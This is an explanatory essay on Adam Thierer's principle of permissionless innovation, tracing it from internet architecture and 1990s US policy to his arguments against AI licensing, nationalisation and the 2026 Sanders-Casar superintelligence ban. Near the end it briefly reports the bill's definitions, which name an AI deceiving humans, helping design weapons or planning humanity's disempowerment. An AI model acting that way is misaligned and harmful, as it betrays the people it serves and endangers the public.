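# Adam Thierer's principle of permissionless innovation and its use against precautionary AI regulation

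## What is permissionless innovation, and where did the idea come from?

Permissionless innovation is the principle in technology policy that people should be free to try new technologies and business models without asking for approval first, and that governments should deal with harms if they appear. The American policy analyst Adam Thierer set out the principle in a book. He was a senior research fellow from 2010 to 2022 at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University in Virginia, according to the center's staff biography, *Adam Thierer*. He then moved to the R Street Institute, a think tank in Washington, where he works on AI and other emerging technologies.

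*Permissionless Innovation* (Thierer, 2014) starts from what Thierer calls "the permission question", which is whether the makers of a new technology must get approval from public officials before they develop and release it. He illustrates the consequences with a home genetic test, a $99 kit from 23andMe that gave customers health information based on their DNA. In 2013 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical products in the United States, ordered the company to stop marketing that information. When the kit returned to the market, the agency allowed only limited results.

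Under permissionless innovation, the company may sell its kit unless someone makes a compelling case that it will seriously harm society. People can address problems if they develop. Under the precautionary principle, as Thierer defines it, the company must wait until it can prove that the kit will cause no harm to individuals, groups, or existing laws, norms and traditions.

The precautionary principle relies mainly on prior approval, or ex ante regulation, which sets rules that a maker must satisfy before building or selling something. For the kit, that could be a licence that the FDA grants only after seeing studies of the test's accuracy. Permissionless innovation relies mainly on after-the-fact remedies, or ex post remedies, which apply once someone has suffered harm or a firm has broken the law. A customer who acted on a false result could sue, the FDA could recall the kit, and the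 Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, could pursue the company for deceptive advertising.

Thierer's principle allows innovation by default and puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict it. In the expanded edition of *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2016) wrote that the principle is "not an absolutist position that denies any role for government". He called it an aspirational goal and accepted that "a dose of precautionary policy" may sometimes be necessary, provided that its supporters can justify it with a rigorous benefit-cost analysis. So the FDA may restrict the kit if it can justify doing so.

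The two principles differ less sharply than these definitions suggest, as Thierer conceded in Technology Liberation Front's *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017), the text of a talk. He thought most defenders of permissionless innovation use the phrase as shorthand for something like "don't rush to regulate". The precautionary principle comes in many versions, and neither camp has an agreed definition of technological harm. His books nonetheless compare a permissive default that allows exceptions with a very strict form of precaution. A milder precautionary law might require accuracy studies only for genetic tests that predict serious disease. A follower of Thierer could support the same law, given good evidence that false results were sending people into needless surgery. Until that evidence existed, though, Thierer's follower would allow the tests to be sold, while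 a supporter of the precautionary law would not.

### From network design to public policy

Thierer does not claim to have coined the phrase, and in the 2017 talk he said he could not find out who used it first. Some people attribute it to Grace Hopper, a computer scientist and US Navy rear admiral, who liked to say that it is easier to ask forgiveness than to get permission. Thierer found no sign that she used the phrase itself, and he took her remark as general advice that could apply to bosses and teachers as well as governments. CircleID's *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) credits Vint Cerf, one of the two engineers who created the internet's basic protocols, with coining it. But in written testimony to the Senate in 2006, Cerf referred to what "some have called" innovation without permission, which makes it doubtful that he coined at least that earlier form of the phrase.

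The idea behind the phrase grew out of engineering. In 1984 three MIT computer scientists, Saltzer, Reed and Clark, argued in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* that building functions such as encryption and error recovery into a network's lower levels often brings little value for the resources it requires. Their argument was about good design and did not address permission, but it had a consequence for permission. If the network merely moves packets and the users' own computers do the rest, someone can add a new service at the edge without the operator having to adapt the network or even know about the service.

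The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig spelled out that consequence. In *End Game* (2000), he described the older arrangement, in which AT&T decided how people could use the telephone network. A year later, in *The Internet Under Siege*, he wrote that innovators on the internet "needed no permission from the network owner". His best example was the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee created in 1990 at CERN, the physics laboratory in Geneva, by adding protocols on top of the internet's existing ones.

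Cerf took the point to Congress. In a November 2005 letter, published on Google's blog in Davidson's *Vint Cerf speaks out on net neutrality* (2005), he wrote that the internet's designers had left "no gatekeepers over new content or services". Three months later he told a Senate Commerce Committee hearing, printed as *Net Neutrality* (2006), that "What we have today is innovation without permission." He listed the web, Yahoo, Amazon and Google as things whose inventors had not had to ask. By 2013 the phrase had become "permissionless innovation". Jari Arkko, then chair of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, named it in IETF's *Permissionless Innovation* (2013) as a goal of standards-writing, alongside reliable technology and interoperability. He noted that Facebook had started without a permit, a new network or a commercial negotiation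 with anyone.

Lessig and Cerf worried that the companies that owned the wires would act as gatekeepers. Cerf, who worked for Google by then, was asking Congress for regulation on both occasions. He wanted a "lightweight but enforceable neutrality rule" to stop broadband companies from favouring some services over others. Thierer credits Cerf in his opening chapter, but in the next sentence he explains the idea as the freedom to offer new services "without seeking the approval of regulators beforehand". This makes the state the gatekeeper instead of the company, and Thierer does not comment on the change. He does argue openly for extending the idea from software to drones, cars and medical devices, and complains that internet advocates ignore its value outside their own field.

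The idea was not entirely Thierer's own. Leslie Daigle, an engineer at the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes the open internet, also considered regulators in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). She described the old telephone networks as closed in two ways, since only the operator could launch a service and the operator needed a regulator's consent. She added that the phrase presupposes that new services will obey local laws. In *Permissionlessness*, a scholarly glossary entry, Nabben and Zargham (2022) complained that people now use "permissionless" so broadly that the word has lost its original meaning in network architecture.

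Freeing innovators from the network owner's veto may require a law, while freeing them from the regulator's veto requires the regulator to hold back. The United States in the 1990s had some of each kind of freedom, so the difference affects what the internet's history can be used to prove.

### The American internet policy of the 1990s

Thierer begins his history with the ARPANET, the Defense Department network from which the internet grew, which was restricted to government business. He quotes a 1982 MIT handbook that warned students against using it for anything else, especially sending email "for commercial profit or political purposes". In his view, the rule limited the network to academics, engineers and officials, and the loss was enormous but nobody could see it at the time, because nobody misses a service that does not yet exist. The network opened to commerce gradually. In the first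 edition of his book, Thierer dated the end of the ban to 1989 in one place and to the early 1990s in another, and in the second edition he also credited a decision by the Clinton administration in the mid-1990s.

Congress then passed the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which, as Thierer stresses, did not subject the internet to the kind of regulation that governed older communications and media. The Act contained Section 230, titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* in the U.S. Code. Its central clause prevents the law from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. Suppose a customer posts a false and damaging story about the genetic test on a web forum. The test's maker can sue the customer but cannot hold the forum liable as the story's publisher. A second clause protects services that remove material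 in good faith. Federal criminal law and intellectual property law still apply, but the section overrides conflicting state laws. Congress also declared it national policy to keep the internet's free market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation".

The Framework for Global Electronic Commerce followed in July 1997. It was a policy paper and bound no private party, but in a directive printed in the White House's *Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents* (1997), Clinton instructed the heads of agencies to be guided by its principles. There were five:

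- The private sector should lead.
- Governments should avoid undue restrictions on online commerce.
- Where governments must act, they should support a legal environment that is predictable, minimal and simple.
- They should recognise the internet's unique qualities, and not assume that telephone and broadcasting rules fit it.
- The same principles should hold across borders.

Thierer often quotes the White House summary's line that the internet should develop as "a market driven arena not a regulated industry". In the full paper, the White House also wanted government to protect privacy and intellectual property, prevent fraud and ensure competition, and thought that electronic payments might eventually need government action to keep them safe and sound.

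The last was the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which barred federal, state and local governments from imposing discriminatory taxes on the internet. Senator Ron Wyden, who helped write it, told the Senate Commerce Committee in 2006 that its principle was to treat the online world like the offline world. At the same hearing, he cited the Act as a precedent for a net neutrality law, which would have regulated broadband companies. Thierer has since offered the Act as a model for AI policy.

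### Did policy cause the success?

Thierer concludes from this sequence that policy attitudes shape an economy's capacity to innovate. The explosion of new services "did not happen by accident", he wrote in the 2016 edition, and he called it "proof positive" of that link. In *White House Overreach on AI*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, Thierer (2024) said that the United States had made freedom to innovate its default while Europe chose heavy mandates. He said 18 of the world's 25 largest digital companies were American, and that it was hard to name a European one on the list.

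The order of events partly supports Thierer, since online retail, search engines and social networks followed the opening to commerce. The individual laws are harder to credit. Congress wrote in Section 230, enacted in February 1996, that online services had already flourished "with a minimum of government regulation". That fits the view that restraint helped, but it also means that growth was under way before any of the three measures of 1996 to 1998. The ARPANET ban is an awkward example too, because it was a condition the government set for using its own network and involved no safety review of new products. Lifting it let commerce in, but we can learn little from that about what happens when an agency like the FDA stops checking genetic tests before they go on sale.

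One common objection is that the state paid for the internet. The Clinton administration acknowledged this in the Framework but added that the private sector had driven the expansion. Cerf, in remarks reproduced in NNSquad's *Vint Cerf*, called long-term, high-risk government funding "important for innovation" and pointed to his own early work. Thierer offers an answer of sorts when he discusses the commercial ban, arguing that most of the network's value went unrealised as long as it served only official purposes. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks public money was enough, but American entrepreneurs were still building on open standards that were developed with Defense Department support and that any of them could use, and a permissive default does not by itself supply such a foundation.

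Section 230 raises a different difficulty, because it shields companies from lawsuits, which are among the after-the-fact remedies that Thierer's principle relies on to deal with harm. He describes the law as an immunity from "onerous liability" and doubts that today's internet would exist without it. If the immunity was essential, the 1990s did not straightforwardly test free entry with liability afterwards, because Congress had also relaxed the liability for online platforms. *Section 230* (2025), a summary by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, traces the law to the principle that people are responsible for their own actions and statements. Whoever wrote a harmful post can still be sued, but the victim loses a claim against the platform, the party that is easiest to find and most able to pay.

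The strongest objection to the causal story concerns telephone lines. Americans first reached the internet by modem, over wires owned by telephone companies that had good reason to resist competitors. Lessig recounts how, from the late 1960s, the government made those companies let customers attach their own equipment, and later made them open their lines to others. After the break-up of AT&T in 1984, the local companies had to give internet providers access on equal terms. In his 2006 testimony, Cerf credited similar rules from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecommunications, and found it "hard to imagine" the commercial internet of the 1990s without them. He had an interest in saying so, since Google wanted similar rules for broadband, but Lessig had made the same argument five years earlier. The argument also complicates the comparison with Europe, because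 the United States had the more inventive internet but was the stricter regulator on this one point. By Lessig's account, European telephone monopolies kept control over how their networks were used because no regulator forced them to share.

Thierer's history of the 1990s in the 2016 edition leaves these rules out. He could reply that regulators had helped create the barriers they later removed, and Lessig's own essay contains an example. In the 1950s AT&T objected to a plastic cup that fitted over a telephone receiver to block out noise, and the FCC sided with the company. Regulators were still a threat in the internet era. Verizon's *Permissionless innovation on the internet* describes how Jeff Pulver tried in the mid-1990s to launch Free World Dial-Up, a service for peer-to-peer communication online. His lawyer advised him to ask the FCC for permission first, for fear that the agency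 would decide to regulate it as a telephone company. Verizon is a carrier and has its own reasons to tell that story, but Pulver's lawyer took the risk seriously. A service like Pulver's depended both on telephone companies being required to carry it and on the FCC choosing not to regulate it.

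## How does Thierer argue for the default, and what would replace prior approval?

Thierer's case for a permissive default begins with companies that lose out while waiting for a regulator's decision, even when the decision goes their way. In the 2016 edition of *Permissionless Innovation*, he draws on the account of Jonathan Askin, legal counsel to Pulver's company in the early 2000s. The company asked the FCC to rule that Free World Dialup was not a telecommunications provider, and the agency took 18 months to agree. Skype, whose foreign founders had not waited for American approval, gained a two-year head start, and Free World Dialup eventually shut down.

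### From unseen costs to the burden of proof

Every restriction has an opportunity cost, which is whatever people give up by choosing it over the alternatives. Thierer borrows a point from Frédéric Bastiat, a nineteenth-century French economist, that people notice a policy's immediate effects and overlook the rest. If the FDA allows an inaccurate genetic test, the misled customers can complain, but if the agency blocks an accurate one, the people whom an early warning would have helped never learn what they missed. Thierer quotes the venture capitalist Tim Chang, who said he would "scream in fear and run away" from a business plan that needed FDA approval.

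Remarks like Chang's show that the approval process deters some investors, but they don't show how many good products it has kept off the market. Some benefits of regulation are just as hard to see, since nobody can name the patient whom a rejected device would have injured. Callers probably lost little when Free World Dialup closed, because Skype offered them a similar service.

Thierer's next premise, which he takes from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, is that people learn safety by trial and error. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky compared anticipation, which means predicting and preventing harms, with resilience, which means learning from errors and recovering from them. A rule that forbids any trial until someone can guarantee its result forbids all trials, because people learn the result by trying. It also keeps old dangers in place, since the untried product might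 be safer than the one already in use. According to Contemporary Thinkers, a website on modern political thought, Wildavsky also argued that banning a slightly toxic chemical with a long record could push people towards one they knew much less about.

Wildavsky usually preferred resilience but accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Ten years earlier, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that if the slightest error could spread into a catastrophe, "we would need to anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover". People can learn safety by trial and error only if they survive the error and can tell what caused it.

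Thierer adds that people adapt to a new technology, first resisting it, then getting used to it and finally taking it for granted. Social pressure drives much of this adaptation. He mentions diners who stack their phones in the middle of the table and make the first person to touch one pay the bill. He admits that this "muddling through" is not always neat, and that serious harms sometimes need legal remedies. Adaptation is weaker evidence than he suggests, though, because people also get used to changes that leave them worse off.

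Thierer concludes from these premises that anyone who wants to restrict a technology in advance must justify doing so. He finds the rule in the work of another political scientist, Ithiel de Sola Pool, who wrote in 1983 that "enforcement must be after the fact, not by prior restraint". Pool was writing about communication, where American courts are already suspicious of prior restraint. Thierer extends the rule to all technologies, so his premises about cost, learning and adaptation must hold for medical devices and aircraft as well as websites.

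### Which precautionary principle does he refute?

Thierer argues that innovation becomes impossible if the precautionary principle guides policy "at every turn". That criticism is fair if the principle demands proof that a new product is harmless, which nobody can supply. But H. Sterling Burnett, himself a critic of the principle, describes it more broadly, saying its supporters want precautionary action wherever harm is possible, even if the evidence is uncertain or absent. That action could be a warning label or a limited release instead of a ban.

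Suppose the FDA let 23andMe sell a thousand kits, compared the results with hospital tests and then decided whether to allow general sale. This precaution would itself involve trial and error, so Wildavsky's paradox would not apply. The delay would still postpone the kits' benefits for other customers, and the agency could weigh that loss against the errors it expected to catch.

One of Thierer's arguments also applies to milder versions of the precautionary principle. He quotes the legal scholar Frank Cross, who wrote that "there is no such thing as a risk-free lunch", because efforts to remove one risk create others. A cautious regulator can accept this and count the new risks too. The remaining disagreement is then mostly about who must produce the evidence, and how much.

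### Technopanics

In *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*, Thierer (2013) adapted the sociological idea of a moral panic to explain why people demand precaution so often. A technopanic is an intense public, political and academic reaction to a new technology, especially to its use by the young. He broke the typical argument into steps, using violent video games as an example: violent games make children violent, so letting children play them will lead to violence, so we should not let them play. He replied that researchers dispute the link, that family life and mental health also matter, that children react differently from one another, and that parents can screen games without a general ban.

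In the 2016 edition he starts from a human tendency to dwell on bad outcomes, especially memorable ones such as plane crashes, and adds six more specific causes:

- Parents forget that their own elders complained about the gadgets of their youth.
- Critics remember the past as better than it was.
- Bad news attracts audiences and sells books.
- Campaign groups and companies gain money or publicity from fear, and established firms use it against new rivals.
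- Academics and cultural critics look down on things that the masses or the young adopt first.
- People worry about how material they dislike will affect others, and ask the government to step in. Psychologists call this the third-person effect.

One of his historical cases is the camera. As photography spread in the late 1800s, the *New York Times* protested against "Kodak fiends" who took pictures of people in public. In 1890 two lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, complained in the *Harvard Law Review* that "instantaneous photographs" had invaded private life, and they called for regulation. Thierer says attitudes changed quickly and etiquette developed to deal with people who misused their cameras.

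The alarm also influenced the law. Thierer calls the Warren and Brandeis essay the most important ever written on privacy law. Later in the book he relies on privacy lawsuits to deal with the misuse of new devices, and those lawsuits owe a good deal to the essay. So the camera is a case of adaptation, but part of it came from people he presents as alarmed.

Past false alarms do not show that the next alarm is false. Thierer chose cases in which the fear faded, and a list that included asbestos and leaded petrol would show that some warnings were right. The causes of a fear also do not determine whether it is justified. A newspaper may print a warning to sell copies and still be right, and a company has its own motives for calling a warning hysterical. Thierer borrows a definition of threat inflation as concern beyond what "a disinterested analysis would justify", so someone has to do that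 analysis before dismissing an alarm as a technopanic.

Thierer anticipates part of this objection. He writes that sceptics will say something worse might happen next time, and answers that people's past success in coping deserves "serious investigation and respect". That success supports some confidence about technologies that resemble the camera or the telephone, but much less about a technology whose first serious failure could be irreversible. He also quotes the writer Joel Garreau's observation that no end-of-the-world prediction has yet come true. This is weak evidence, because nobody would be left to make the observation if one had.

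### When does he accept precaution?

Readers of the first edition mainly wanted to know when precaution does make sense. The preface to the 2014 edition lacked the later caveat that permissionless innovation is not absolutist, and Thierer added a section to the 2016 edition to answer them. He accepts that the possible harm is sometimes so catastrophic that trial and error cannot continue, and mentions restrictions on owning uranium and bazookas. He then sets out five contrasts:

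| Precaution might make sense when harm is | Precaution generally does not make sense when harm is |
|---|---|
| Highly probable | Highly improbable |
| Tangible (physical) | Intangible (psychic) |
| Immediate | Distant, or on an unclear timeline |
| Irreversible | Reversible or changeable |
| Catastrophic | Mundane or trivial |

Thierer would apply "at least a light version" of the precautionary principle to harms that meet these criteria. He calls this narrower rule an "anti-catastrophe principle". Everything except the clearest worst cases would remain under the permissive default.

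Thierer requires a benefit-cost analysis modeled on the procedure of the White House Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews federal regulations. Under that procedure, an agency must explain the problem, identify alternatives (including not regulating), and estimate the benefits and costs, in numbers where it can. Thierer complained that the FTC and the FCC did not have to follow this procedure at the time. He also wants regulators to check whether they could enforce the rule, whether it would create new dangers, and whether something milder would work.

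Thierer does not explain how to decide when the criteria conflict. If a genetic test kit gives a false result that leads to needless surgery, the harm is physical and irreversible, but it is a disaster only for the patient, not for society, and it may be rare. Requiring all five criteria would exempt the kit from precaution, but it might also exempt uranium, because any particular owner is unlikely to build a bomb. Requiring only one would subject kitchen knives to precaution, since minor cuts are probable, physical and immediate. Thierer's wording suggests that he wants most or all of the criteria met, which would exclude harms that build up slowly even if they are irreversible.

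Benefit-cost analysis can resolve some of these conflicts. In Thierer's table, a 1 per cent chance of losing $100 billion counts against precaution because the probability is low, and for precaution because the loss is large. Benefit-cost analysis combines the two into an expected cost of $1 billion, the same as for a certain loss of $1 billion. But the calculation needs a probability, and a new technology may have no record from which to estimate one. In that case, Thierer's default is to let the technology proceed.

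Two other passages make the test harder to apply. Elsewhere in the 2016 edition, Thierer says that policymakers should not restrict new technologies without clear evidence of "actual, not merely hypothesized, harm". Taken literally, that would rule out acting before a first catastrophe. He also thinks prudence is easier to justify for human cloning and genetic experimentation, because they raise questions about what it means to be human. None of the five contrasts covers that concern.

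### Has the default made America richer than Europe?

The 2016 edition also added a longer treatment of technology's critics, a section on automation and jobs, and more case studies and recommendations. Its main addition was a chapter comparing American and European policy. Thierer cites a survey in which 11 of the world's 15 most valuable internet companies were American and none was European, with their combined value put at nearly $2.5 trillion. In 2015 Apple, Google and Facebook were each worth more than all of Europe's "unicorns" (technology firms valued at over $1 billion) combined. He also cites a ranking by the consultancy Booz & Company in which nine of the ten most innovative companies were American.

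Thierer attributes the gap to a European fear of failure and to Europe's precautionary policies, above all the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which restricted how companies could collect and use personal data. The gap is large, but the figures do not show how much each cause contributed. Fear of failure may deter entrepreneurs whatever the privacy law allows. European firms also had to sell across many languages and national legal systems, while American firms had a large home market and more venture capital. Thierer presents the flow of investment to the United States as a result of its policy, but investment also helps companies grow. The Booz ranking is weaker evidence because it includes 3M, General Electric and Procter & Gamble, which were successful long before governments made internet policy.

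Some of the chapter's own examples complicate the comparison. Thierer praises the United Kingdom, then in the European Union, for being more welcoming than the United States to drones, driverless cars and 23andMe's test. He calls the movement of innovators to friendlier jurisdictions "global innovation arbitrage", and reports that Amazon told American regulators it would have to send more of its drone research abroad. Amazon was lobbying for looser rules, but a specific decision about where to test drones is better evidence that regulation matters than the total value of a continent's companies.

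### Existing law, courts and education

Thierer would rely first on existing laws instead of permits. The threat of damages gives firms a reason to make their products safer. Contract law holds companies to their promises, while trespass and "Peeping Tom" laws cover some misuses of drones and cameras. The FTC can act against an unfair practice if the injury is substantial, the benefits do not outweigh it, and consumers could not reasonably have avoided it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article in a Harvard law journal, argues for similar restraint and against the habit of passing new statutes for each anticipated technological danger.

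Education is the other main replacement. Thierer wants schools to teach children how to behave and protect themselves online, and government to run public campaigns like those for preventing forest fires and wearing seat belts. He also wants companies to build privacy and security into their products from the start. If a new rule is still needed, he prefers disclosure requirements to restrictions. He would have every new technology law expire after 18 months to two years unless lawmakers renew it.

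Some of his comparisons leave out the prior rules that support these remedies. He suggests that courts could hold drone operators liable for damage as they do car drivers, but drivers need a licence before they can drive. Seat-belt campaigns likewise ran alongside laws requiring people to wear belts. After-the-fact remedies often work best with some prior approval, which makes it harder to judge how well they would work alone.

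### The pacing problem and evasive entrepreneurs

In his later work, Thierer puts more weight on the practical claim that governments are losing the ability to control technology in advance. Technology tends to change faster than the law, which is known as the pacing problem. In *Evasive Entrepreneurs and the Future of Governance*, Thierer (2020) described two ways this weakens regulators. New technologies arrive while officials are still trying to understand earlier ones, and once people rely on a product, it is very hard to take away.

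The second effect is a problem for Thierer's own position. Permissionless innovation relies on society being able to deal with problems after they appear, but it may be too late by then if officials cannot easily remove a popular product. A supporter of prior approval could use the same fact to argue for acting before the product has millions of users.

Evasive entrepreneurs are innovators who use new technology to get around rules or to press officials to change them. The 2016 edition already gave the example of volunteers who 3D-printed prosthetic hands for children without asking the FDA. Thierer calls such behaviour "technological civil disobedience" and argues that people should tolerate some of it because it supplies useful products, helps people earn a living and shows officials which rules have outlived their purpose. In Cato Unbound's *Voice, Exit, and Innovation* (2020), he linked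 it to the economist Albert Hirschman's argument that the possibility of leaving an organisation, or "exit", makes the organisation listen. Thierer also warns of a "compliance paradox", in which stricter enforcement of unpopular rules produces more evasion.

This argument is easier to accept for the volunteers than for a large company. People who break a law on principle usually do so openly and accept the penalty, whereas a firm may treat the fine as a business expense and gain an advantage over rivals who obey. Thierer says that people are generally free to act as they wish so long as they do not harm others, and that evasion is not about escaping the law altogether. But the evader decides, at least at first, whether a rule is pointless or protects someone, and the people it protects may have had no say.

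### Soft law

Thierer advises governments to rely more on soft law. American Action Forum's *What Policymakers Need to Know About Soft Law*, by his co-author Ryan Hagemann, quotes a standard definition of soft law as arrangements that create expectations but "are not directly enforceable". Soft law includes industry standards, voluntary codes, agency guidance and "sandboxes", in which firms try out a product under special rules. For example, an agency and the makers of genetic tests might agree on how to report uncertain results and revise the agreement every year without passing a law.

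In 2018 Hagemann, Huddleston Skees and Thierer argued in *Soft Law for Hard Problems* that this was already happening and that the traditional regulatory system was in its "twilight". Their examples were driverless cars, drones, connected devices and advanced medical technology. The article partly describes what agencies do, and it concluded that soft law would become the norm in many industries "for better or worse". It also suggested ways to limit the risks of soft law.

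Critics object that a voluntary rule may not bind the firms that most need it. Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Limits of ‘Soft Law’ Approach to Tech Regulation* quotes Jennifer Huddleston, one of the article's authors, who accepts that informal norms "may lack enforcement power". Organisations can create some enforcement themselves. Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, by researchers who studied soft-law programmes for AI, lists committees, indicators and internal procedures among the available tools, but an organisation can usually ignore a committee it has set up itself.

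Thierer concedes that soft law has many shortcomings, but he argues in *“Soft Law” & Emerging Tech Governance* that it adapts faster than hard law and "operates in the shadow" of it. If a testing company advertises that it follows an accuracy code and then breaks the code, the FTC can pursue it for deception. This is a good answer for companies that make public promises, but it does not address companies that never adopt a code.

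Soft law also has a weaker claim to democratic authority. Legislators do not vote on an industry code, and the people who negotiate it are often those who can afford to attend the meetings. Thierer (2022), in *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, replied in effect that the democratic alternative is not working, because Congress has failed to keep up and has handed most policy questions to agencies that are also overwhelmed. The legal scholar Gary Marchant reaches a similar view in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem in AI*. Adapting Churchill's remark about democracy, he suggests that soft law may be the worst form of governance except for all the others.

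This is a reasonable defence of soft law as a stopgap, but a legislature's slowness does not give an unelected group the authority to take its place. Soft law is also a danger by Thierer's own standards. A small company that depends on an agency's goodwill may treat "voluntary" guidance as an order, which would bring back the need for permission without the vote that a statute requires.

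## How has Thierer used the principle against AI licences, pauses and state laws?

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked a Senate Judiciary subcommittee for a new federal agency. The agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" in AI and withdraw licences from developers that failed safety standards. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than six months earlier. Senator Dick Durbin called it "historic" that technology companies were coming to Congress to ask for regulation.

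Thierer and a co-author replied in the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* that the United States had never had a regulator for general-purpose technologies such as software or computers. It had relied on the courts, consumer protection law, competition and rules for particular uses, such as medical devices. A licence requirement would put an AI developer in the position 23andMe was in with its genetic test, unable to sell anything until an official agreed.

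### Licences and a federal AI agency

The essay argued that developers update AI systems every week or even every day, so a formal audit might be obsolete before anyone finished it. Each required sign-off would also give opponents of AI another chance to block a product. These are serious problems for a law that covers every change to every chatbot. Altman's narrower proposal applied only to the most capable systems. A regulator could examine one before its release without reviewing each minor update, though someone would still have to decide which updates were minor.

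Thierer and his co-author also expected a new agency to end up serving the companies it regulated, which economists call regulatory capture. The firms that helped design the first rules could use them to raise their rivals' costs. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Tom Wheeler, a supporter of AI regulation who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, when it oversaw more than three million licences to use the airwaves. In *Licensing AI is not the answer* (Brookings, 2024), he wrote that those licences had shut out competitors and enriched their holders, while the industry gradually persuaded the government to weaken the public duties that came with the licences.

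Wheeler still wanted a dedicated federal agency, which would set standards for the effects of AI and enforce them against all developers, not only a few large licence holders. He gave the example of Tickle Me Elmo, a toy that gave off a weak radio signal. The toy had to meet FCC standards for such signals, but the FCC did not tell the manufacturer how to design it. Any company that met the standard could sell a toy, so this approach protects incumbents less than a limited number of licences would. If a product must pass before it goes on sale, however, the approach is still a form of prior approval, and Thierer's complaint about delay would apply.

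The next dispute is whether existing agencies can regulate AI. According to the R Street Institute essay, there are 15 cabinet agencies, 50 independent commissions and over 430 federal departments. Car and medical regulators can already recall dangerous products, and the FTC can pursue deceptive ones. AI in a car poses different risks from AI in a music app, so the essay argued that people who understand cars should judge the risks of AI in cars. An agency responsible for every use of AI would regulate the whole economy and become, in effect, a "shadow legislator".

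That argument works well for uses that belong to one industry, but less well for a general-purpose model that can help one customer write advertisements and another break into computers, because the risk exists before anyone has chosen a use. Wheeler added that many of the laws existing agencies enforce date from the industrial age. Thierer and his co-author did want regulators to look for high risks that neither existing agencies nor social norms dealt with, and to fill any gaps first by expanding an existing agency's role.

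In a TIME article excerpted in R Street Institute's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*, Thierer also warned that enforcing licences would require "Orwellian" surveillance to stop unlicensed developers from training frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Wheeler's experience gives this some support. The FCC used vans with direction-finding equipment to hunt for pirate radio stations, and one station it closed consisted of a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. Wheeler expected "pirate AI" to be just as feasible, because anyone can download an open-source model and modify it.

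How much surveillance a licence would need depends on the threshold. Training a model with 10²⁵ calculations, the figure in a bill now before Congress, would take a chip that performs 10¹⁵ calculations a second more than 300 years. A developer therefore needs thousands of chips, and inspectors could watch only large data centres. But Thierer's warning about surveillance becomes more persuasive over time, because better chips and methods let developers reach the same capabilities with less computing. The government would then have to lower the threshold and watch more people, or accept that the licence no longer covered the dangerous systems.

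Thierer also doubted that other countries, especially China, would follow American rules. If they did not, a licence would slow American developers and leave much of the risk in place. This is a strong argument against a long national pause, but a weaker one against safety tests that add a few weeks to a model's release. It also gives supporters of regulation a reason to seek an international agreement.

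### Nationalisation, pauses and the Sanders-Casar bill

By 2026 some politicians wanted to go beyond licences and give the government a stake in AI companies or their profits. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, proposed that the government own half of the large AI companies, and Trump administration officials reportedly held early talks with developers about taking shares or part of their profits. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, published by the R Street Institute in June 2026, Thierer called outright ownership "hard" nationalisation and the sharing of equity or profits "soft" nationalisation. He rejected both because officials would end up choosing which companies and technical approaches to support, a choice he would leave to competition.

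Thierer called "broad-based taxes or generally applicable regulations" more sensible ways to deal with concerns about AI. He objects to rules that single out AI and put officials in charge of its development.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would do exactly that. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced it on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It has four main parts:

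- **A permanent ban on superintelligence.** In their summary, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, define this as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.
- **A ban on warning signs.** Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them.
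- **A pause.** As Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports, work would stop on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set rules. Companies that build or sell advanced AI would then need a charter from the department.
- **Penalties.** Individuals could receive up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty".

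After the pause, developers would have to send the department their plans before building a system and get its approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These requirements directly oppose permissionless innovation.

Thierer and his colleague Nicholas Thielman attacked the bill five days after its introduction, in R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026). They objected to the prison sentences, the new department and the "indeterminate" pause. "Indeterminate" is fair, since the pause has conditions for ending but no end date. The Senate could prolong it without a vote by being slow to confirm the department's leaders. Their claim that the bill envisions "comprehensive government control" of AI goes further than Casar's own account. He said the bill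 would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

The ban on systems with warning signs supports Thierer and Thielman's case better than the pause does. The six signs include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and, according to Roll Call, the ability to deceive humans and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Reason points out that the sponsors said today's models can automate research and hack into computers, so by their own description the bill would outlaw systems already in use. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. A court might read the terms more narrowly, but an engineer who faced prison would not want to rely on that.

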